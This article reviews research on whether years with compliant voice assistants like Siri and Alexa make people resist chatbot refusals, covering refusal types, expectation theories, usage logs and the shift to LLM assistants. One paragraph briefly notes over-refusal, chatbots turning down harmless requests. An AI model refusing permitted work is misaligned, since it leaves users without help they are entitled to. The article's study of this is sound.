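# How habituation to compliant assistants shapes public acceptance of AI refusals

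## The claim and its premises

Habituation to compliant assistants is a proposed explanation for why people dislike it when an AI system refuses a request. A compliant assistant never objects to a request on principle, though it may fail to carry it out. The voice assistants that came before large language models (the original Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant) fit this description, but chatbots built on those models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, do not, because their developers train them to decline some requests. According to the explanation, years of using the older assistants led people to expect machines to obey, so a refusal on principle now feels like a malfunction and is harder to accept. This causal claim has several parts, and most of the evidence on it comes from studies done for other purposes.

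### Kinds of refusal

Suppose a shop owner asks an assistant to write a fake five-star review. The assistant might reply "I can't help with that", "I don't know how to do that", or "I won't write a fake review, but I can help you ask real customers for one". In all three cases, the owner doesn't get the fake review.

"I won't write a fake review" is a principled refusal, which a system gives because its rules or values count against the request. Some studies call this an ethical refusal. "I don't know how to do that" is a technical refusal, which a system gives because it lacks the ability or access to do what the user asked. That reply would have been true from an early voice assistant, but it would be an excuse from a current chatbot, which can easily write a paragraph of praise. In an epistemic refusal, the system declines because it doesn't know enough to answer, as an assistant may do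 if the owner asks whether the shop across the street buys its reviews.

Researchers draw these distinctions differently. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) divided refusals into those where a model should not comply and those where it cannot, and put uncertainty in the "cannot" group. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) likewise counted lack of knowledge as technical, so the technical group includes epistemic refusals. Pasch labeled replies that gave both an ethical and a technical reason as ethical. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) further split principled refusals into policy-based ones, which cite the system's own rules, and ethics-based ones, which present the request itself as wrong. They did so because the two assign blame differently. A policy-based refusal puts the blame on whoever wrote the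 policy, and an ethics-based one puts it on the person who asked, whereas a refusal based on inability puts it on the assistant.

"I can't help with that" gives no reason, and Li and colleagues call such a reply bare. The shop owner cannot tell what kind of refusal it is, because "can't" covers both inability and prohibition. Pasch's sample ethical refusal, in answer to a question about hacking a computer, is "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request." In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) used "I'm unable to answer that question" as a refusal for lack of knowledge. Either sentence could express either kind of refusal. An owner who suspects that fake reviews are wrong may guess that a rule lies behind the reply, but one who sees them as ordinary marketing has no reason to, and may well reword the request and try again.

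Bare refusals, which give no explanation, are less common than they used to be. Li and colleagues put 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and found that 23 percent of the refusals were bare, while 70 percent gave an ethical reason. Much of that 23 percent came from three older models: GPT-4o, whose refusals were bare 92 percent of the time, and two versions of Llama 3.1. People who formed their impression of refusals from that generation of models probably met many bare ones. Since every prompt was harmful, the study did not measure how chatbots word refusals of everyday requests.

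### Three meanings of habituation

The word "habituation" runs together a fading response, a learned expectation and a shifted reference point. These would leave different traces in the evidence.

In psychology, habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. People who move in beside a railway, for example, soon stop noticing the trains. The nearest findings about machines concern novelty. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes research in which children at first learned more from a robot tutor than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage shrank after three weeks. In another study, people talked with a chatbot over three weeks and found it less likable with each conversation. Their response weakened, but it was a response to a new machine, with no obvious connection to compliance. Habituation in this strict sense even works against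 the claim, because people who are refused repeatedly should come to mind refusals less.

A learned expectation is a prediction that a person forms from past cases. A shop owner who has given Alexa orders for years without hearing an objection will not expect one from a chatbot. This prediction may become a view about what assistants ought to do, which is closer to expecting obedience. But if it remains only a prediction, a few refusals should be enough to correct it.

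The third possibility is a shift in the reference point, the level from which people count gains and losses. If a café has given free refills for years, a charge for the second cup feels like a loss, even to a customer who read the notice on the door. *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) draws on a related idea from consumer research, that satisfaction depends on how performance compares with an established standard. A reference point can remain after the expectation has gone. An owner who has learned that chatbots decline to write fake reviews no longer predicts compliance but may still feel deprived of it.

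The habituation claim needs the learned expectation, because people see a refusal as a fault only if they suppose that a working assistant would have complied. It also needs the shifted reference point if it is to explain resistance among people who have used chatbots for years and have seen many refusals. It does not need habituation in the strict psychological sense. It keeps only the idea that compliance has become so normal that users no longer notice it, which is what "habituation" usually means in this subject.

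### Two theories behind the research

Many of the studies use expectation violation theory, which the communication scholar Judee Burgoon began to develop in the late 1970s from work on how close people stand to one another. People's expectations of an exchange come from social norms, the partner and the setting. When the partner behaves outside the expected range, the person's attention shifts from the message to the partner, and the person then judges whether the surprise was welcome. That judgment depends partly on the partner's standing, since people interpret an ambiguous act more kindly when it comes from someone they find competent or attractive. Behavior can be expected or unexpected, and welcome or unwelcome, which gives four cases. A refusal the shop owner didn't expect is a negative violation, and one the owner expected is a negative confirmation. The assistant's offer to help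 ask real customers for reviews might be a positive violation if the owner expected a lecture. If the assistant wrote the review, as the owner assumed it would, that would be a positive confirmation.

If refusals are hard to accept because they break expectations, a surprising refusal should do more damage than an expected one. Two studies of closely related questions found no such difference. In *Application of Expectancy Violations Theory to Communication*, Burgoon, Bonito and colleagues (2016) had people work through a decision with computer-generated characters. Negative violations of expectations led to no worse outcomes than negative confirmations. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyzed 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates and modeled each student's weekly use from what had happened the week before. Replies in which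 ChatGPT stated a limitation, which students soon learned to anticipate, predicted at least as large a fall in use as unexpected wrong or inconsistent answers did (coefficients of −12.0 and −9.4, with predictors on a common scale).

That result deserves some caution. The limitations were largely technical, such as having no live data or being unable to see an image, so the comparison provides little evidence about refusals on principle. Ammari and colleagues also had to infer students' expectations from their next messages. In a second model, of how long students kept using ChatGPT, both kinds of reply were associated with longer use. Still, the finding counts against any version of the claim that rests on surprise alone. It counts less against the reference-point version, because a student can foresee a refusal and still feel the loss of the answer. The much simpler idea that people want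 answers fits the finding equally well.

The other theory is called "computers are social actors". Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed experiments in which people applied social rules and expectations to computers without thinking about it. In the standard example, a 1994 experiment on politeness, students worked with a computer tutor and then rated it, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. The ten students who used the same machine gave the tutor higher ratings than the ten who used the other one (5.6 against 4.5), much as people speak more kindly of an interviewer to the interviewer's face.

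Heyselaar repeated that experiment in 2022 with 132 participants and found no difference between the two groups, which both averaged 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that people treat a technology socially only while it is new, although some participants may have been polite on both computers because they assumed the two shared their data. The 2026 article *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the theory should still hold for chatbots, which are newer than desktop computers and give stronger social cues. That is reasonable, but the politeness experiments did not test it.

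The theory may not support the habituation claim. People refuse one another all the time and understand a refusal as a decision. A shop owner who treated a chatbot as a social partner might take offense at "I won't write a fake review" but would be unlikely to conclude that the chatbot was broken. Pasch uses the theory in this way to argue that ethical refusals can come across as paternalistic. Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) proposed a revision in *Building a stronger CASA* that fits the habituation claim better. They argue that people may develop social scripts specific to machines, whereas the original theory held that people apply the scripts they use with one another. Years with Alexa could teach people a script in which the user gives an order and the machine carries it out. However, Gambino and colleagues proposed the idea as a general extension of the theory, and whether anyone has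 learned that particular script is an empirical question.

### The argument in five premises

Written out as a chain, the argument has five premises, each of which could turn out to be false.

1. *Voice assistants taught people to expect compliance.* Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, describe Siri and Alexa as narrow AI, for tasks such as working out which command a user meant. Such a system might fail to carry out a command, but it had little capacity to object to one. Evidence that users came away expecting failure, more than obedience, would count against the premise.

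2. *The expectation carries over to chatbots.* If so, a chatbot's refusal should surprise long-time users of voice assistants more than it surprises people who never had one. The premise is in trouble if the two groups react alike, or if people regard chatbots as a different sort of thing from the start.

3. *Users read a refusal that breaks the expectation as a malfunction.* The shop owner would conclude that the product is faulty, and perhaps restart the app. What would count against this is people explaining refusals, when someone asks them, by a rule, a cautious company or something in their own request. Low ratings alone cannot settle the matter, since the owner may recognize a decision perfectly well and dislike it.

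4. *The malfunction reading lowers acceptance and trust.* Acceptance here means willingness to regard a refusal as legitimate and to keep using the system, even when disappointed. Trust means willingness to rely on it. The premise fails if users who suspect a fault turn out to be as forgiving as users who see a decision, or more so. There is already some reason to worry about it. Pasch found, in votes between pairs of chatbot answers, that people punish ethical refusals more than technical ones, and if apparent inability did the damage one would expect the reverse. The finding is not decisive, because a bare ethical refusal may itself look like a fault to the person voting.

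5. *Design can change the reading.* "I won't write a fake review" should make it plain that a rule is at work, and users should then accept the refusal more readily than "I can't help with that". Evidence against the premise would be clearer wording that leaves people's interpretation where it was, or that changes the interpretation without any gain in acceptance. The offer to help ask real customers muddies the comparison, since the owner may simply be glad of something useful. A clean test would hold the amount of help constant.

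The historical part of the argument, from voice assistants to lower trust, requires all of the first four premises. If each has an 80 percent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true is about 41 percent. The premise about design depends less on the others, because clearer wording could help even if voice assistants had no effect on how people react to refusals. An experiment on the whole sequence would have to randomly assign people to years with or without compliant assistants, which is hardly practical, so researchers have to gather evidence for each step separately.

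Four other explanations would account for many of the same complaints. People may simply want the answer, so any refusal disappoints them, regardless of the reason for it or which assistants they used before. They may feel judged. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of mental health conversations with chatbots, users reported feeling insulted and surveilled when the system took their intent to be risky. The refusal may often be a mistake, since chatbots sometimes turn down harmless requests (over-refusal), and annoyance is then a fair response. Or the habit may be real but come from chatbots themselves. The 2024 study *Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot* gives this some support, since most participants took their baseline from earlier chatbots, but they expected a generic customer-service exchange, not obedience.

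## What voice assistants taught people to expect

Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant almost never objected to a request, but they often failed to carry it out. For example, a user who asked about tomorrow's weather might get an offer to search the web instead of a forecast. The first premise, that voice assistants taught people to expect compliance, therefore depends on whether users concluded that the assistants were always willing to help or that they were often unable to.

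### Daily use and daily failure

For *Like Having a Really Bad PA*, Luger and Sellen (2016) interviewed 14 people in late 2014 and early 2015 who had each used a voice assistant regularly for at least a month. Ten used Siri, five used Google Now (the forerunner of Google Assistant) and one used Microsoft's Cortana; two people used more than one. Most spoke to their assistant every day, typically to check the weather or set a reminder while driving, cycling or looking after children. They started with ordinary sentences, and when these failed they cut them down to keywords, slowed their speech or changed their accent.

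Users soon limited what they asked for after the assistants failed. In most cases, two to six failures at an important task settled a user's expectations. One user, Sarah, gave Siri the benefit of the doubt and then decided "you're always going to be rubbish." Another gave up asking Siri to book cinema tickets after several attempts. Many would not let an assistant place a call because they feared it would ring the wrong person. All of them reported that the assistant had fallen short of their initial expectations. They were volunteers who had kept using the technology, so people who had given it up may well have had worse experiences.

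Device logs give a rough idea of how often voice assistants made errors. In a 2019 study that Mozilla summarized, Tawfiq Ammari and researchers at Mozilla and Yahoo collected the command histories of 170 smart-speaker owners. The 82 Alexa owners had given 193,665 commands, about 18 each per day of use. The 88 Google Home owners had given 65,499, an average of 23 each per day, though the median was only 10. People mostly played music, looked things up and controlled lights and other devices. In 11 percent of the Alexa entries and 17 percent of the Google Home entries, the device had failed to understand a command or had mistaken other conversation for one. The two percentages aren't comparable, because the devices record errors differently. Alexa owners would have had about two errors per day of use, on average.

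*Ignorance is Bliss?* (Seymour and Such, 2023) cites higher figures from other research. In one set of Alexa logs, 26 percent of requests came quickly after another request, which is typical of a failed first attempt, and 9.6 percent of the rest were accidental activations or speech that Alexa could not process. Together these make up about a third of all requests. This probably overstates the failure rate, since people also make requests in quick succession to skip songs or turn the volume down further. Another study found that 30 percent of responses to news requests were irrelevant or failed.

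Later devices still had the problem. For *Challenges and Opportunities for the Design of Smart Speakers* (2023), Long and Chilton interviewed 15 active Alexa users between October 2021 and February 2022. The 11 who gave their details had used Alexa for 4.2 years on average, so they resemble the long-time users the habituation claim describes. Eleven of the 15 described frustrating experiences with even simple tasks. One asked for the news headlines and got a podcast, and four had to repeat commands because Alexa didn't understand their accent or a culture-specific word.

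Many people did not use voice assistants long enough to form a habit. In one survey, 98 percent of iPhone owners had tried Siri, but only 30 percent used it regularly. Citing Amazon's internal documents, Anand (2021) reported in *Alexa, Why Are You Still Here?* that in some years 15 to 25 percent of new Alexa users were no longer active in their second week. Amazon disputed the report, saying that use was growing and that the vast majority of people who register a device are still active a month later (*Alexa Faces Uphill Battle to Hold User Interest*, 2021). Both claims could be true, since the 75 to 85 percent who were still active are a large majority.

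People who kept using voice assistants settled into a narrow routine. One Amazon memo estimated that new users had found half of the features they would ever use within three hours, although Amazon replied that the figure dated from 2016 and no longer held. In the Google Home logs, people made some kinds of command longer over time but explored few new topics. Heavy users were a selected group who had kept the commands that worked and dropped the others, so assistants probably complied with their later requests more often than the overall failure rates suggest.

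### What "sorry, I can't" came to mean

None of these studies asked people how they interpreted a spoken "sorry, I can't", so the evidence is indirect. Often the assistants didn't say even that, and instead played the wrong thing, showed a page of search results or gave no response. Luger and Sellen's participants all regarded a switch to on-screen search results as a failure.

People's reactions suggest they thought the assistant was unable to do what they asked. They reworded the command, spoke more clearly, gave up or went back to setting timers. These reactions make sense if a machine has misheard or lacks a function, but would make little sense if it had considered the request and decided against it, when offering an argument or a reason would be more relevant.

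Their experience gave them good grounds for this reading. Suppose an Alexa owner had two errors a day on 200 days and never had a request refused. A standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet is to divide one by the number of cases plus two. That puts the chance that the next unmet request is a refusal at 1 in 402, or about a quarter of one percent. Nobody keeps such a tally, and an owner would not notice every error, particularly when the device misheard background talk, but even 50 remembered failures would put the chance at only about 2 percent.

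So people may have learned to interpret a refusal as a fault without learning to expect obedience. A shop owner who asks a chatbot for a fake review and reads "I can't help with that" may be applying years of experience with assistants that said "can't" when they were unable to do the task. This explanation keeps the argument's third premise, that users read refusals as malfunctions, but gives up much of the first. It also removes most of the surprise from a refusal, because someone whose requests to Siri have often failed doesn't expect every request to succeed.

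The two explanations predict different reactions to the wording of a refusal. If people learned from voice assistants' failures to treat a refusal as a technical problem, then "I won't write a fake review" should clear up the misunderstanding, because no voice assistant ever used those words to report one. If people learned from the assistants' obedience to expect machines to do as they are told, the same sentence should be harder to accept than "I can't", since it openly defies that expectation. Someone who has learned from failures will also reword the request and try again, whereas someone who expects obedience is more likely to object to the refusal itself.

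Users also sometimes blame themselves when an assistant fails. Luger and Sellen found that participants with more technical knowledge tended to blame the technology when a task failed, while those who described themselves as non-technical tended to blame themselves. One said that Siri "would confuse words" but also that he hadn't been using the right ones. Others said they felt stupid or slow. Some of Long and Chilton's participants likewise blamed themselves for not finding more advanced abilities they believed Alexa had. A user with this history might take a chatbot's refusal as a sign that they phrased the request badly, rather than as a malfunction or a decision.

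Blaming the machine doesn't always make people less forgiving, either. The technically minded participants in Luger and Sellen's study tended to be more tolerant of failure. Rob, a data analyst, said errors didn't really annoy him because he knew how hard speech recognition was. Seymour and Such note that people can be satisfied with an exchange even when the assistant fails at the task. If the same holds for chatbots, seeing a refusal as a malfunction could soften people's reaction to it, contrary to the fourth premise. But technical knowledge may explain both the blame and the tolerance, so the interviews don't show that one led to the other.

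Some users thought the assistants had attitudes. Sarah, who compared Siri to a bad boyfriend and a bad personal assistant, thanked it sarcastically after a failure and swore that it answered in the same tone. Other participants heard anger or humor. The jokes that developers had built in probably encouraged these impressions. But nothing in the interviews suggests that anyone thought an assistant might have reasons to refuse a request.

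The evidence for learned compliance is better within the narrow set of tasks that worked. Six of Long and Chilton's participants described successful exchanges in which they gave a short command, such as to turn on a light or time some pasta, and, in the researchers' words, "Alexa obeyed". Often the only answer was a single chime. People probably did come to expect the machine to carry out these orders, but the expectation was limited to particular tasks, which users often dismissed as trivial. An owner may be certain that Alexa will set a timer and still not know what to expect when someone asks a machine to write a fake review, which voice assistants could never do.

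One way to separate an assistant's willingness from its ability is to ask people to imagine one that cannot fail. In *Eliciting and Analysing Users' Envisioned Dialogues with Perfect Voice Assistants*, Völkel, Buschek and colleagues (2021) asked 205 native speakers of British English to write both sides of a conversation with such an assistant, assuming no technical limits. About 94 percent had used a voice assistant at least once, and a third used one daily. They wrote 1,835 dialogues, covering eight everyday situations and one of their own choosing. Only three people had the assistant refuse anything, in four dialogues. In one, it declined to turn the music up because the noise was keeping it awake. At most another 8.3 percent of participants had it contradict the user.

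Participants could have had any assistant they liked and hardly ever chose one that said no, but this is only weak support for the premise because the situations gave the assistant little reason to refuse. Participants wrote about finding film times, packing for Italy and falling asleep. Most of the contradictions appeared in the scenario closest to a conflict, which involved loud music and noise-sensitive neighbors. In every argument that participants wrote, the user gave way to the assistant. Many participants also wanted more initiative than any voice assistant then showed. In their dialogues, 39 percent had the assistant offer an opinion, sometimes that the music was too loud, and 83 percent had it propose a next step that the user hadn't asked for. People wanted a capable helper, but the study doesn't show whether using Alexa had anything to do with that, and someone who had never owned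 a voice assistant might well have written the same dialogues.

The premise therefore seems right for a small set of household commands but doubtful for machines in general. For other requests, there is more evidence that people learned that assistants often can't do what they ask.

### Complaints that Alexa doesn't listen

At first glance, reviews of the Alexa app seem to be direct evidence that people expected obedience. *Human Value Requirements in AI Systems* (2023) examined 1,003 reviews and identified 34 human values that mattered to the reviewers. It concluded that the app ignored 23 of these values, including obedience.

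*Exploring Qualitative Research Using LLMs* (Bano, Zowghi and Whittle, 2023) printed 18 reviews from this line of research with the reasons for each label. A single analyst put "Alexa doesn't listen to me" under obedience and explained that Alexa was disobedient. Another reviewer complained that Alexa had stopped responding to everyday commands. The analyst put that review under authority because, in the analyst's words, Alexa "does whatever she wants". The reviewer had offered several possibilities, that Alexa didn't respond, didn't understand or was ignoring the commands, and two of these are plain malfunctions.

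The labels for these complaints varied. The analyst classified a review saying that Alexa didn't listen properly and had "a mind of its own" under freedom, and one comparing it to a dog with selective hearing under intelligence. Bano and colleagues then had two AI models classify the same reviews. ChatGPT 3.5 labelled "Alexa doesn't listen to me" as restraint, and GPT-4 labelled it as control. Across all 18 reviews, the two models came close to the analyst's classification in only six and five cases, respectively. Such labels are weak evidence that Alexa's users valued obedience as such.

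The reviewers' language is more informative. People complained about faulty speech recognition as though the device were being willful, much as a driver says that a car refuses to start. This makes complaints hard to interpret. When a user says that an assistant "won't listen", the user could equally mean a broken microphone, a misunderstood command or a refusal on principle. App reviews also overrepresent people with something to complain about, and a reviewer who wants the product to work is asking for reliability, which people wanted from household appliances long before voice assistants existed.

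### Refusing abuse

Voice assistants did decline some things on principle, chiefly insults and sexual harassment. UNESCO's 2019 report *I'd Blush If I Could*, named after a reply Siri used to give to a sexist insult, criticized companies for giving assistants female voices by default and having them respond to abuse with deflection or flirtation. It urged developers to program assistants to discourage such language. The report also expressed concern that assistants that obey commands whatever the user's tone would reinforce the idea of women as obliging helpers. This concern is close to the habituation claim, but the report did not measure whether people's expectations had changed.

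By the time the report came out, Apple had changed Siri's reply to the insult to "I don't know how to respond to that." Apple had evidently decided that Siri should not play along, but the new reply sounds as if the software couldn't process the insult. A user who heard it would have learned once again that an assistant says no when it doesn't know what to do. Amazon made the decision more visible by having Alexa say "I'm not going to respond to that", a rare case of a voice assistant speaking as if it had a choice.

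In *#MeToo Alexa* (2018), Amanda Cercas Curry and Verena Rieser tested how a range of systems responded to sexually harassing remarks. The commercial assistants mostly avoided answering. Older chatbots built on hand-written rules often deflected, while systems trained on conversation data were frequently incoherent and sometimes seemed flirtatious or responded aggressively. Avoidance is a weak kind of refusal because the user gets no reply to the advance but also no indication that a rule prevents one.

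In a follow-up, *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents* (2019), Curry and Rieser asked members of the public to rate how appropriate the different replies were. Polite refusal consistently scored well, while ratings of some other strategies varied with the rater's age and the severity of the abuse. So by 2019, after years of Siri and Alexa, people could recognize and approve of a principled refusal from a machine, which suggests they had not come to regard every refusal as a defect.

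However, the raters were judging remarks that the researchers showed them and were not being turned down themselves. A voice assistant that declines a sexual advance also withholds no useful service, so the result doesn't show how the shop owner would feel about losing the fake review. Most users probably went for years without hearing one of these replies, because only people who abused their assistant or tried it out for fun would have heard them.

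### Whether giving orders became a habit

If years of commanding machines had formed a strong habit, it might show in how people speak to one another. Parents worried early on that children who barked orders at Alexa would start to do the same to their families. Burton and Gaskin tested the idea with adults in *Thank You, Siri* (2019) and found no significant relationship between how politely people treated digital assistants and how politely they treated other people. This result doesn't support the fear that curtness toward assistants spreads, but it doesn't rule out a small effect, and a survey at one point in time can't track a habit as it forms.

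In *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (2021), Hiniker and colleagues ran an experiment with 22 children aged 5 to 10 and their parents. A conversational agent sometimes slowed its speech and taught the children to say a made-up word, "bungo", to speed it up again. When a parent later spoke slowly, most of the children tried the word on the parent, often as a shared joke. Far fewer used it with a researcher they hardly knew.

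The children carried a routine from a machine to a person within a single session, so such transfer is possible. They also seem to have judged whom to use it with, since a word that amuses a parent might puzzle a stranger. But "bungo" was a new, playful word without the rudeness that parents worry about. The experiment did not test whether a commanding tone transfers, and no child in it learned that an assistant must obey.

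There are also signs that people can order a machine about and still value courtesy. In Völkel and colleagues' study, 92 percent of participants included a polite phrase such as "please" or "thank you" in their dialogues with a perfect assistant. An Alexa reviewer quoted by Bano and colleagues was indignant that newer devices no longer said "thank you" or "you're welcome" as the original had, and called the programmers selfish and disrespectful.

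These studies are the nearest direct tests of a habit of command, but they bear only indirectly on the premise. Burton and Gaskin, and Hiniker and colleagues, looked for effects on how people treat other people. Someone could be polite to colleagues and still assume that any machine will follow orders. That assumption would have to transfer from one machine to another, such as from a kitchen speaker to a chatbot, which may be easier than transferring from a machine to a parent.

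## Whether the expectation carries over to chatbots

Someone who has told Alexa to turn off the lights every night for years may bring that experience to a first conversation with ChatGPT, or may treat ChatGPT as something new. The second premise depends on the experience carrying over, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether it does. The closest evidence is a study of how people's use of older systems relates to what they expect of ChatGPT, but it covers what people think a chatbot can do rather than what they think it will agree to do.

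### What users of voice assistants expected of ChatGPT

Liu, Karimnazarov and White (2025), in *Trapped by Expectations*, studied functional fixedness, the tendency to see only the familiar use of a tool. In the classic demonstration, people struggle to use a box of tacks as a candle holder because they see it only as a container. Liu and colleagues suspected that people used to search engines or voice assistants would treat ChatGPT like one.

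They recruited 540 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept data from 450, after removing people who rushed the questionnaire or failed an attention check. Participants reported how often they used chatbots, search engines and voice assistants such as Alexa and Cortana. They then read a list of 18 things a person might want from ChatGPT, such as step-by-step instructions or help in weighing a decision. For each one, they judged whether ChatGPT could always do it, could do it fully or partly with the right prompt, or was unlikely to do it at all. After this, they started one of six tasks. Some had to decide whether employers should use AI in hiring, for example, while others ranked three diets or three kinds of home insulation. They had up to 20 minutes with ChatGPT and had to send at least four prompts.

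People who used voice assistants more tended to expect less of ChatGPT on four of the 18 items, including tutorials (a correlation of −0.117) and decision support (−0.101). Heavier use didn't go with higher expectations on any item. Liu and colleagues think that people who are used to giving Alexa narrow instructions doubt that a chatbot can handle anything complex. This fits what users would have learned from voice assistants' frequent failures. The lower expectations don't rule out an expectation of obedience, since people can expect a machine to obey while doubting its ability.

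These correlations are very small. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with the other, which is about 1.5 percent for the strongest of the four (−0.121) and 1 percent for −0.101. Among pairs of participants who differed on both measures, the heavier user of voice assistants would have the lower expectation in roughly 54 pairs out of 100, compared with 50 if there were no relationship.

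Some of the correlations may even be due to chance. With 450 people, a correlation as large as −0.101 would turn up about 3 percent of the time if the two things were unrelated, and there were 54 correlations, one for each of 18 items with each of three kinds of system. Liu and colleagues report that the results survived a correction for multiple comparisons, but the method they name, if applied to all 54, would have required that probability to be below 1 percent.

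The correlations also can't show cause, because participants chose for themselves how much to use Alexa. People who want only simple things from a machine may be happier with a voice assistant, in which case their low expectations came before the habit. Daily users may also differ from others in age, education or enthusiasm for technology. Liu and colleagues analyzed each kind of system separately, but someone who talks to Alexa every day may well use ChatGPT every day too.

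The sample also included only about 25 people (5.5 percent) who had never used a voice assistant, the group most needed to test the premise. Liu and colleagues therefore combined them with occasional users when comparing behavior. They asked how often participants used an assistant, but not for how many years. The paper also gives the share of frequent users as 22 percent in one place and 27 percent in another, so even the basic figures are a little uncertain.

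### Command-like prompts

How people wrote to ChatGPT gives the premise more support. Frequent users of voice assistants used the fewest hedges, such as "maybe" and "I guess", and the fewest conversational fillers, such as "well" and "you know". As the conversation went on, they also sent a growing share of narrowly specified requests, while frequent users of chatbots and search engines referred back more often to earlier parts of the conversation. Liu and colleagues describe the voice assistant users' style as directive and command-like. A shop owner who wrote this way would type "Write a five-star review of my shop" without preamble.

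The habit of phrasing requests as commands does seem to carry over to chatbots, at least weakly, but that is far from showing that people expect chatbots to obey. People also write "chop the onions" in a recipe without thinking about who will obey. The tasks also told participants to "compare", "evaluate" and "rank", which would have encouraged anyone to write the same way.

Liu and colleagues' overall figures don't support their further claim that frequent users of voice assistants are rigid and vary their prompts less. Frequent users varied their prompts slightly more than people who used voice assistants occasionally or never, though the difference was not significant. The typical similarity between one prompt and the others was 0.116 for frequent users and 0.140 for the rest. Frequent users repeated themselves more in only one of the four types of task.

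People who used search engines daily wrote prompts with a median length of 60 characters, against 23 for those who seldom or never used them, and they kept closer to the wording of the task. Voice assistant use made no significant difference to either. This matters for the habituation claim because search engines also rarely refuse or criticize a request. A shop owner who searches for how to write fake reviews gets a page of links and no comment on the plan. If older technology did teach people to expect an answer to whatever they ask, search engines are at least as likely a source of that expectation as Siri and Alexa, and nearly everyone uses them. It is unknown whether frequent searchers resent a chatbot's refusals more than other people do.

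### When ChatGPT fell short

After each reply, participants marked whether it had exceeded, met or failed to meet their expectations. Judging by the averages, Liu and colleagues scored these answers as 3, 2 and 1. The median was 2.5 for both frequent and regular users of voice assistants and 2.33 for people who used them occasionally or never. The difference was statistically significant but small, equivalent to marking one more reply in six as better than expected.

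Frequent users of voice assistants were, if anything, slightly less disappointed by ChatGPT, perhaps because their lower expectations were easier to exceed. But frequent ChatGPT users also gave higher ratings than people who had rarely or never used it (2.6 against 2.4), even though heavier use of ChatGPT was associated with higher expectations on two items. People who use a lot of technology may therefore rate it more generously. Neither explanation suggests that years of using Alexa lead people to expect more than ChatGPT delivers. However, the ratings don't show how people react to refusals, which Liu and colleagues did not study. Questions about diets and insulation give a chatbot little reason to refuse.

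When a reply fell short, participants made their next prompt longer and used a wider range of words, but took no longer to write it. Siri's users had instead cut their sentences down to keywords. This suggests that people treat a chatbot as a system that can use detail, which is weak evidence against the idea that they simply carry over their habits from voice assistants. The finding would be more informative if Liu and colleagues had reported whether frequent Alexa users reacted the same way as everyone else.

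The study also required participants to send four prompts before they could finish, so they couldn't give up after one bad answer, as people can at home. If someone responds to "I can't help with that" by adding detail, they are treating a decision as a misunderstanding, and the habit of elaborating works against them.

Disappointment with individual replies was only weakly related to how people felt about the whole session. The share of replies that fell short of expectations correlated with satisfaction at −0.143, which accounts for about 2 percent of the variation, and had no detectable relationship with how well participants thought they had done the task. The time they spent writing prompts predicted their satisfaction better (0.192). These results give no reason to think that a broken expectation by itself has a large effect on satisfaction, though a refusal may well matter more than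 a mediocre answer about insulation.

### Expectations that did not fit the system

A smaller study at the University of Stuttgart gives a stronger sign that expectations matter. In *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction*, Vanderlyn, Väth and Vu (2024) had 63 people look up the rules for claiming business travel expenses. Each person had about three conversations with one of three text-based systems, all of which used the same prepared tree of questions and replies. The question-and-answer system returned the closest match at once. The step-by-step system worked through the tree one question at a time. The adaptive system either answered immediately or asked for more information, depending on the user's wording.

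Before they started, participants rated eight statements about what such a system could understand and how it would reply. They disagreed widely about whether they would need keywords or full sentences, and whether to expect a direct answer or a long exchange. Earlier assistants had not taught these people a single shared idea of how to talk to a machine.

The expectations made the most difference when they didn't match the system. People who expected a long exchange got fewer successful answers from the question-and-answer system than people who didn't, and found it less usable. People who expected to begin with a vague question and let the system narrow it down did better than others with the step-by-step system, which works much like that. Vanderlyn and colleagues checked eight expectations against five outcomes for each of three systems, a total of 120 comparisons, with only about 20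 people per system. They found 27 significant effects, where chance alone would produce about six, so the general pattern is probably real, but any single effect could be a fluke.

People also revised their expectations quickly. After three short conversations with the question-and-answer system, users' belief that it would help them clarify a vague question fell by 2.35 points on a five-point scale. If people drop an expectation of compliance as readily, years of using Alexa would make little difference to someone who has used ChatGPT for a month. A shifted reference point could still outlast the expectation, but the questionnaire did not measure that.

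The step-by-step system shows that people can dislike a system without being surprised by it. Its users barely changed their expectations, apparently because it was about as unhelpful as they had expected: eight of the 22 thought it hadn't understood them. They gave it a usability score of 37 out of 100, against 58 for the question-and-answer system and 63 for the adaptive one. It was also the least successful, with 44 percent of conversations reaching the right answer, compared with 57 and 77 percent for the other two. Users evidently cared whether they got the right answer, even if they hadn't expected to get it.

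No participant in this study encountered a refusal. The results concern what happens once someone has the wrong expectation. They do not establish where that expectation came from, and Vanderlyn and colleagues did not trace it to Siri or Alexa.

### Households that switched assistants

Since 2025, Google, Amazon and Apple have been replacing their voice assistants with ones built on large language models, often on the same devices. This comes closer to the situation the habituation claim describes than any laboratory study does, because people who have given orders to a kitchen speaker for years now give them to a chatbot. Google replaced Assistant with Gemini on phones in September 2026 and will retire Assistant on home devices on August 2, 2027, according to *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users* (Steele, 2026). *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*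 (Hively, 2026) reports that every Prime membership now includes the new Alexa+. Apple released Siri AI in mid-September 2026, but iPhone owners have to turn it on themselves and can go back to the old version.

Many people disliked the change, and they complained overwhelmingly about things that had stopped working. *Users say 'Gemini as the Google Assistant is a disaster'* (Sharma, 2026) describes a Reddit discussion in which people reported that Gemini couldn't find their contacts, rang a business with a similar name or failed to set an alarm. One person now asked a partner with an iPhone to set kitchen timers. Complaints about Siri AI are similar. *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now* (Stinson, 2026) mentions a shopping list that Siri read out only in part, lights that didn't turn on and accents it didn't recognize.

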